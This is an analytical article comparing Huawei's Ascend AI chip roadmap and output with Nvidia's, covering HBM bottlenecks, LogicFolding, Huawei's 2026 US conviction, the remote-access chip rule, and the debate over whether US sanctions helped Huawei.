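Epoch AI made these forecasts before Huawei moved up the launch of its next chips. On 17 September 2026, Huawei brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, and the 960PR by one quarter, according to *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布！新款AI芯片将提前9个月推出* (董, 2026).

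The 17.5-fold gap for 2027 compares Nvidia's Rubin with the Ascend 950, so it is out of date if Huawei keeps to the new schedule. In petaflops at four-bit precision:

Rubin against the 950DT: 35 ÷ 2 = 17.5

Rubin against the 960DT: 35 ÷ 4 ≈ 8.8

Rubin against the 960PR: 35 ÷ 8 ≈ 4.4

The figure of 8 petaflops for the 960PR comes from *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026). 董 reports only that both chips double their performance, which would mean 4 petaflops. If 李 is right, the 960PR will reach the four-bit speed that Epoch AI expected from the Ascend 970, but in 2027 instead of late 2028. Epoch AI considers that speed close to that of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Huawei would be less than three years behind on this one measure, instead of four.

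Customers may have to wait longer than the chip dates suggest. 李 reports that air-cooled systems with the 960 will go on sale in the second quarter of 2027 and liquid-cooled ones in the third. 董 puts both a quarter later.

The new dates do much less for Huawei's total output, because the 960DT needs so much memory. It can have up to 288 gigabytes, enough for three of the 96-gigabyte 950DTs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei is making in 2026:

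Three 950DTs: 3 × 0.51 ≈ 1.5 H100-equivalents

One 960DT: about 1.0 H100-equivalent

As long as HBM is the bottleneck, an early switch to the 960DT could therefore reduce Huawei's total computing power by a third, unless Huawei sold a version with less memory. The switch makes sense for customers who need stronger chips, but it doesn't overturn Epoch AI's forecast. Huawei also admitted at the September event that supply could not keep up with demand, as Peddie (2026) noted in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

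### What LogicFolding could change after 2030

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense through 2030, since SMIC's next process increases density by only around 20%. Until 2030 Huawei therefore depends on bigger dies and packages to improve its chips. TSMC is enlarging its packages too, so Nvidia can make the same improvements with better transistors.

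LogicFolding, Huawei's plan to stack layers of circuits, starts with its phone chips. Their density is due to rise from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in 2025 to 238 million in 2026, 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031. Two complete layers at the 2025 density would give only 310 million, so the 2031 target needs a third layer, denser circuits or some other advance that Huawei has not yet demonstrated.

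Huawei compares the 2031 target with the density of a 1.4-nanometre process, which TSMC aims to have in production by 2029. Epoch AI says Huawei's stacked chips would still use more power, cost more and be faulty more often than ordinary 1.4-nanometre chips.

Nvidia will probably stack its circuits sooner than Huawei. Its Feynman chip, due in 2028, will reportedly use TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process, and two such layers would exceed 500 million transistors per square millimetre. The Ascend 970, due the same year, will have about 137 million, so Nvidia's density advantage would grow from about two times to nearly four. The first Ascend with LogicFolding is due in 2030. If a later Ascend reached 400 million, Feynman would be about 1.3 times as dense, but by then Nvidia might be selling Feynman's successor.

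Stacking could also help Huawei with memory. Data now enters and leaves a processor through its edges. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles its perimeter, so the space for circuits grows faster than the space for connections. Memory bonded directly on top of the processor could connect across the whole surface. If Huawei managed this with large AI chips, fewer of their circuits would sit idle for lack of data.

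The equipment becomes harder to import as the number of layers grows. Stacks of three or more layers rely more on vertical connections through the silicon, and US controls cover some of the machines that etch and fill those connections. The controls therefore don't hinder Huawei much until about the point where it needs the extra layers for its 2031 target.

### Where Huawei looks stronger

Huawei trails Nvidia by less in memory bandwidth than in computing power. A 950DT has half the bandwidth of a B300 but less than a sixth of its four-bit speed. Across all 1.5 million Ascend chips of 2026, Huawei has 5% to 6% of Nvidia's total bandwidth and 3.8% of its computing power. Epoch AI expects that with Chinese HBM alone, the bandwidth share would rise from 1.4% in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

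Huawei also seemed to match Nvidia on bandwidth per dollar. At the prices Epoch AI assumed, US$20,000 for the 950DT and US$40,000 for the B300, both chips gave 0.2 gigabytes a second per dollar. But a 950DT card now costs more than 250,000 yuan, or about US$37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) attributes such increases to soaring HBM costs. At the new price, the 950DT provides about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300, and Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per dollar widens from 3.4 times to more than six.

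But Chinese companies cannot simply buy a B300 for US$40,000. The unofficial price of a server with Nvidia's older H200s is about 750,000 yuan per chip. An H200 has 4.8 terabytes a second of bandwidth, and the 950DT has 4. At those prices, the Ascend card offers about two and a half times as much bandwidth per yuan, though the Nvidia price includes the rest of the server.

Huawei does not need to match Nvidia's output to supply China. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports that Huawei puts China's inference demand at about 500 trillion tokens a day. At the rates that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated for DeepSeek's Ascend chips, serving that demand would take roughly 470,000 to 730,000 chips with the smaller V4 model, or 1.7 to 2.6 million with the larger one. Huawei's 2026 production could therefore meet much of China's current inference demand, though training would need more chips.

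But Huawei expects demand to grow 2,000-fold by 2030, to about a million trillion tokens a day. In Epoch AI's generous case for that year, Huawei's annual output is 14 to 20 times what it is in 2026. The chips already installed and more efficient models would help, and Huawei has an interest in predicting high demand. Still, its forecast implies that China will remain short of computing power unless models need far less of it to run.

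The shortage is already affecting Huawei's plans abroad. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported a retreat in September. The retreat cannot have been complete, since a cluster for foreign customers began operating in November.

Some analysts are more optimistic about Huawei than Epoch AI is. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley wrote that "the effective gap is narrowing" because Huawei is improving its packaging, networks and software together, The Straits Times reported. H100-equivalents do not measure that kind of progress. Huawei says that its network lets a 100,000-chip cluster train at 35% of its theoretical speed instead of 20%, according to 李. The same chips would do 1.75 times as much work.

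That would be a large gain, but it would not necessarily reduce the 26-fold gap to 15-fold. H100-equivalents are calculated as if both companies' chips achieved the same share of their theoretical speed. If Huawei's chips previously achieved a smaller share, some of the gain would only remove a disadvantage that Epoch AI's total had left out. Huawei's evidence also comes partly from simulation. 杨 reports that a Huawei laboratory simulated a 100,000-chip cluster and found an even larger improvement over ordinary eight-chip servers.

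Huawei may already outsell Nvidia in China. Eric Xu said that Ascend chips now do so, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though Huawei acknowledged that data on Nvidia's share is hard to collect. The claim is plausible because Beijing has been holding back Nvidia's sales. Even if true, it would not mean that Huawei makes better chips or could win the same customers in an open market.

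### "Eventually" and "by 2031"

Ren predicted that China would eventually overtake the United States. It is very unlikely to do so in AI computing power by 2031. Even if Huawei achieved Epoch AI's generous case for 2030, it would have to increase its output another six- to eightfold in a single year just to reach Nvidia's forecast for 2028.

It is harder to rule out Huawei catching up at a later date. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to halve between 2026 and 2028, from about 200 times to about 100. If the lead kept halving every two years, Huawei would catch up around 2041. If it halved every year from 2028, Huawei would catch up around 2035. Nobody can forecast chip production that far ahead, so these dates are only a rough guide to how long catching up might take.

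Huawei could get there sooner if it became better than Nvidia at stacking circuits, or if Nvidia ran into the physical limits that Huawei's chief semiconductor scientist predicts. A Chinese extreme ultraviolet machine would probably help more than either, because it would let SMIC print denser chips in fewer steps. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have one in production before 2030.

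## November 2026: a conviction, a new chip rule and the dispute over sanctions

Ren spoke to The New York Times in October 2026, while a jury in Brooklyn was hearing evidence against Huawei. US prosecutors began the case in 2018, during Trump's first term, and it came to trial in September 2026, during his second. In the interview Ren thanked Trump, whose government was prosecuting the company. The interview appeared two days after Huawei was convicted, which made his thanks look like the company's reply to Washington after the verdict.

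The verdict mostly concerns how Huawei grew before 2019. A US chip rule that took effect on 19 November matters more to Huawei's AI business, because it could lead customers who have so far rented Nvidia's chips abroad to switch to Huawei.

### The charges

Huawei did business in Iran through a company called Skycom. According to Converge Digest's summary of the 2019 indictment, Huawei told banks from 2007 onward that Skycom was a separate company and that Huawei complied with US sanctions. The US Department of Justice counted Skycom among Huawei's "official and unofficial subsidiaries".

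The difference mattered to the banks because payments in dollars usually pass through the United States. A bank that moves dollars for a business in Iran can break American sanctions even if it does not know who the customer really is. Prosecutors based the bank fraud charges on allegations that Huawei lied to several banks about its Iranian business.

The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese tech giant Huawei convicted in US over Iran sanctions, espionage, fraud* reports that, according to the Justice Department, Skycom provided access to mobile networks, helped Iranian intelligence monitor and censor internet use, and set up surveillance cameras that helped the authorities pursue protesters.

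Prosecutors added the trade-secret and racketeering conspiracy charges in 2020. Sisak and Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, describe some of the episodes for the Associated Press. Huawei allegedly sold routers containing source code copied from a competitor. A person working for Huawei slipped into another company's booth at a Chicago trade show to photograph the circuits inside a networking device. A Huawei employee also took a robotic arm from a competitor's laboratory to be photographed and measured. Frank (2026), in *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*, reports that the code came from Cisco and the arm from a T-Mobile testing robot.

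None of these episodes involves AI chips, so the conviction is not evidence that Ascend is built on stolen designs. A reader could easily conclude otherwise from Frank, who discusses the verdict alongside Huawei's rise as a rival to Nvidia. The better-documented complaint about Ascend is that Huawei obtained processor dies from TSMC through other companies, which happened after prosecutors had drawn up these charges.

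Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, told the jury that prosecutors had turned isolated wrongdoing by a few of the company's more than 200,000 employees into a grand conspiracy. He said the Cisco code was more than 20 years old and that Huawei had recalled the routers it had sold in the United States. He argued that much of the supposedly secret material was already public. He also said Huawei had paid billions of dollars in licence fees, three-quarters of it to American companies.

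### The verdict

The trial lasted 11 weeks and the jury deliberated for four days (Davis, 2026, *Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets*). Prosecutors called more than 60 witnesses and the defence called 15 (Freifeld, 2026, *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*).

On 24 November the jury found Huawei and three affiliates guilty on 10 of 12 counts. The affiliates were the Chinese company Huawei Device and the American companies Futurewei and Huawei Device USA, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). The convictions cover conspiracy to steal trade secrets, wire and bank fraud, sanctions violations, conspiracy to defraud the United States and conspiracy to launder money.

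The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy and of conspiring to obstruct justice. The racketeering law is aimed at groups that conduct their affairs through a pattern of crimes, and prosecutors mostly use it against organised crime and drug gangs. A jury can therefore find that a company committed several frauds without finding that it conducted its business through such a pattern.

US officials and Huawei have both claimed more than the verdict supports. Tysen Duva, who runs the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said Huawei had built its empire "on a foundation of fraud, theft, and deception". That is close to the racketeering charge, of which the jury had just acquitted the company. Huawei said the acquittal confirmed that the racketeering allegations had no factual basis, but an acquittal means only that prosecutors did not prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt. The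 same jury found that Huawei had defrauded banks and conspired to steal trade secrets.

*华为声明：对RICO指控无罪裁决表示欢迎* (超角度, 2026) reproduces Huawei's full statement in Chinese. In it, Huawei describes the five trade-secret disputes in the case as civil matters resolved over the past two decades. It adds that no court has ever found that it deliberately infringed intellectual property, or ordered it to pay damages for stealing trade secrets. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because companies often settle such disputes before a court decides who was right, and a settlement between two companies does not stop the government from prosecuting.

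The verdict also affects the case for the sanctions, because the Commerce Department cited the original indictment when it put Huawei on the Entity List. The jury acquitted Huawei over obstruction but convicted it over Iran, the more important of the two accusations, so the listing now has a stronger legal basis unless Huawei wins its appeal.

### Penalties and consequences

Heberlig said the company fully expected to appeal. Sentencing is set for 14 September 2027, and the judge could order Huawei to pay fines, give up property and compensate victims. Sisak and Neumeister report that the total could reach billions of dollars. No individual was on trial. Prosecutors had charged Meng Wanzhou, Ren's daughter, but she reached an agreement with them in 2021 and went home to China. China freed two Canadians at the same time, and the United States later dropped her case.

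A large penalty would hurt Huawei, but the company could afford it without having to stop developing Ascend. An illustrative penalty of US$3 billion would be roughly a third of its 2025 net profit and 11% of that year's research budget.

Huawei is unlikely to lose many American customers over the conviction, because it has so few. US phone companies have been unable to buy its equipment for years, and other Western countries, including Britain and Canada, have restricted it too. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects the verdict to have little effect on the company. He told Ganglani (2026), in *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*, that it would "only strengthen Beijing's resolve to support Huawei". Roberts thinks the sanctions had already strengthened that resolve. If he is right, American pressure has given Beijing more reason to favour Huawei as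 a national champion, which supports Ren's claim even though he was joking when he thanked Trump.

### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent American AI chips that they were not allowed to import. As CFR noted in December 2025, US controls let them use the chips through cloud services but not own and operate them. A laboratory in Beijing could send its data and programs to a data centre abroad, train a model on Nvidia's chips there and download the result. Even a trillion-parameter model takes up only one or two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

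On 16 November 2026 the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, as Stan reported. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that since 19 November these chips have required a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The interim final rule took effect before the agency had considered public comments, so officials may still revise it.

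The rule is not a complete ban, because the government can grant licences and smaller Chinese customers may not count as significant. But a data-centre owner who depends on American chips now has a good reason to turn away large Chinese customers. Those customers cannot easily buy Nvidia's chips at home either, because Nvidia has stopped shipping even its US-approved AI chips to China.

Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

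A rough calculation shows how many Huawei chips Moonshot would need to keep up that pace. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, and that the final run uses a fifth or less of a project's computing. If it uses exactly a fifth:

50,000 × 49 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 12 million chip-days

12 million ÷ 183 days ≈ 67,000 chips

Moonshot would therefore need about 67,000 of the chips running all year, or half as many if it released one major model a year. That is about a fifth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and DeepSeek alone wants at least half of them.

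The rule will therefore increase demand for Ascend chips much faster than Huawei can increase supply. Eric Xu said in September that Huawei could not make enough AI chips and servers even for customers in mainland China. In the short term, the extra demand would mostly let Huawei raise its prices and choose its customers. It could still help Huawei in the long run, because laboratories without access to Nvidia's chips must adapt their software to other chips. Alibaba and other Chinese chipmakers would also benefit.

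On 3 December, lawmakers in Congress were considering stricter limits on chip exports as part of the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Judging by its title, they wanted the president's support first.

### The case that sanctions helped

Xu's claim in June 2026 was broader than Ren's thanks because it concerned the growth of China's whole semiconductor industry. The summary in *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China’s massive semiconductor supply chain* attributes this growth to a coordinated response across the industry and to the hundreds of chips that Huawei's engineers developed.

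The number of chips is weak evidence. Phones and network equipment contain many kinds of chip, including simple ones that regulate power, and many of Huawei's new designs probably replaced parts it used to buy.

Before 2019, a Chinese company that made chipmaking machines needed a factory to test them, but factories had little reason to risk their wafers on untested machines when they could buy proven American ones. Chip designers likewise had little reason to work around a Chinese factory's weaknesses while TSMC would take their orders. These choices were sensible for each company, but together they kept Chinese suppliers from improving. By cutting off foreign suppliers, Washington gave Huawei, SMIC and the Chinese toolmakers a reason to solve these problems together.

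Protection from competition with Nvidia may have helped Huawei in a similar way. Chinese laboratories did little training on Ascend while they could buy Nvidia's chips, so few found faults in Huawei's hardware and software. China Telecom had to rearrange a model's layers and reserve processor cores to train well on 8,192 Ascend chips. Huawei and later customers can use what China Telecom learned.

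The work was also urgent. Huawei's managers would probably not have replaced 13,000 parts in three years if the old ones had still been available.

Ren and Xu have an obvious interest in making this argument, which also presents years of forced repairs as an achievement. Roberts, who has no obvious commercial interest, said something similar, but he was giving an opinion about Beijing's motives and had no measurement of how much support the sanctions added.

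### The case that they still hold Huawei back

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Huawei's record shows that the controls are working. He believes China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He thinks controls can have the most effect on AI chips because making them is the main American advantage.

McGuire's best evidence concerns manufacturing. He attributes SMIC's difficulty in getting beyond 7 nanometres to the controls on chipmaking equipment. The last Nvidia chip made at that node was the A100, from 2020. He calculated that even if Huawei made 100 times as many AI chips by 2027, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

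McGuire also notes that demand keeps growing. The computing power used to train the most advanced models has increased 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If that continued for three years while Chinese chip output doubled every year, a leading training run would need 74 times as much computing power, while supply would grow only eightfold. China would make many more chips and still have a worse shortage. Xu's admission in September supports this part of the argument, and it is more persuasive because Xu had credited the sanctions with building China's chip industry three months earlier.

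McGuire was also defending a position. He was arguing against the Trump administration's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which the administration had justified partly by pointing to Huawei's progress. He warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. He also thought China's refusal to import Nvidia's weaker H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips.

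That guess has not held up well, because Washington offered a better chip and Beijing still kept most of the supply out. Chinese officials may still be bargaining for something, but they seem to care more about protecting Chinese chipmakers than McGuire assumed. This makes Xu's argument about protected demand more plausible, though Beijing is now providing much of the protection itself.

### Different sanctions, different effects

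Part of the disagreement arises because "sanctions" covers several measures that affected Huawei in different ways.

| US measure | What Huawei lost | What Huawei gained |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, 2019 | American parts and Google's phone apps | A reason to develop Chinese suppliers |
| Foundry rules, 2020 | TSMC's factories | Closer work with SMIC |
| Limits on AI chips for China, 2022 | Very little | Customers who could not buy Nvidia's best chips |
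| Limits on chipmaking machines, 2022 | Better and cheaper chips from SMIC | More demand for machines from Chinese companies it backs |
| Limits on high-bandwidth memory, 2024 | Legal supplies of fast memory from South Korea | A reason to develop Chinese memory |
| Rule on overseas data centres, 2026 | Nothing obvious | Possibly, customers who rented Nvidia's chips |

Ren thanked Trump, whose first administration put Huawei on the Entity List and cut it off from TSMC. Those measures forced Huawei to build a Chinese supply chain, but the Biden administration and the Chinese government did more to create a market for Ascend. The Biden administration imposed the 2022 limits on Nvidia, and Beijing held back sales of the H20 and H200 that Trump has licensed in his second term.

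Beijing's behaviour suggests that it sees the same difference. In 2025 it asked Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory while discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's processors. Chinese officials would not have made that request if they believed that every American restriction made China stronger.

### What would have happened without them

Huawei would probably have made AI chips even without sanctions, since it was designing advanced processors and researching AI before they began. It could also have kept using TSMC's newer processes and bought memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Its chips in 2026 would almost certainly be better than the Ascend 950.

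Without the export controls, Huawei's Ascend chips might also have had fewer buyers, because Nvidia dominated the Chinese market before the controls. A better Ascend would have competed with Nvidia's best products, sold at normal prices. Huawei might have won customers through its networks and large sales force, as it did in telecoms, but nobody can say how many.

China wanted its own chips long before 2019, as opponents of the view that sanctions built the industry rightly point out. It set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 industrial plan a year later. The money and the policy would have continued without Trump. But Huawei was still buying billions of dollars' worth of American parts in 2018, and Ren wanted to keep buying them. The company pursued self-reliance across its whole supply chain only after sanctions took away the alternatives.

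Huawei's first large shipments of AI chips relied heavily on processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Gaps in the sanctions therefore contributed a great deal to the rise that Ren and Xu attribute to the sanctions themselves. If the controls had worked as intended, Huawei would have had fewer chips to sell while its Chinese suppliers were still learning.

### Self-reliance and shortage

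Sanctions can speed up a country's self-reliance and limit its AI at the same time. As an invented example, suppose Chinese companies would have 100 units of AI computing power without sanctions, including 10 from Chinese chips. With sanctions, they have 40 units, including 25 from Chinese chips. Chinese chips then provide two and a half times as much computing power, and over 60% of the total instead of 10%, but Chinese companies have 60% less computing power overall.

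Xu's argument is about the increase from 10 to 25, and McGuire's is about the fall from 100 to 40. The evidence supports both on the direction of the change but is much weaker on the size, because nobody knows how far the Chinese industry would have advanced with state money alone.

Whether the sanctions were worth it for Washington depends partly on timing. A shortage that lasts until the early 2030s would matter a great deal if the most important AI systems arrive before then. If the competition lasts for decades, the United States may regret making Huawei a determined customer for Chinese factories and toolmakers.

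The argument about 2019 also doesn't settle what Washington should do now. Huawei has already redesigned its products and found Chinese suppliers, and it would be unlikely to trust American ones again soon. Lifting the controls today would not undo that, but it would give Huawei better memory and SMIC better machines.

Huawei and Nvidia also want different controls relaxed. Huawei would gain most if Washington eased the limits on memory, machines and foundries but kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. Nvidia wants to sell those chips there. Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive on 12 November but was back 11 days later, according to Frank, so he still gains from presenting Huawei as a formidable competitor. On that point he and Ren help each other, even though Huawei would lose customers if Washington allowed the sales and Beijing let the chips in.
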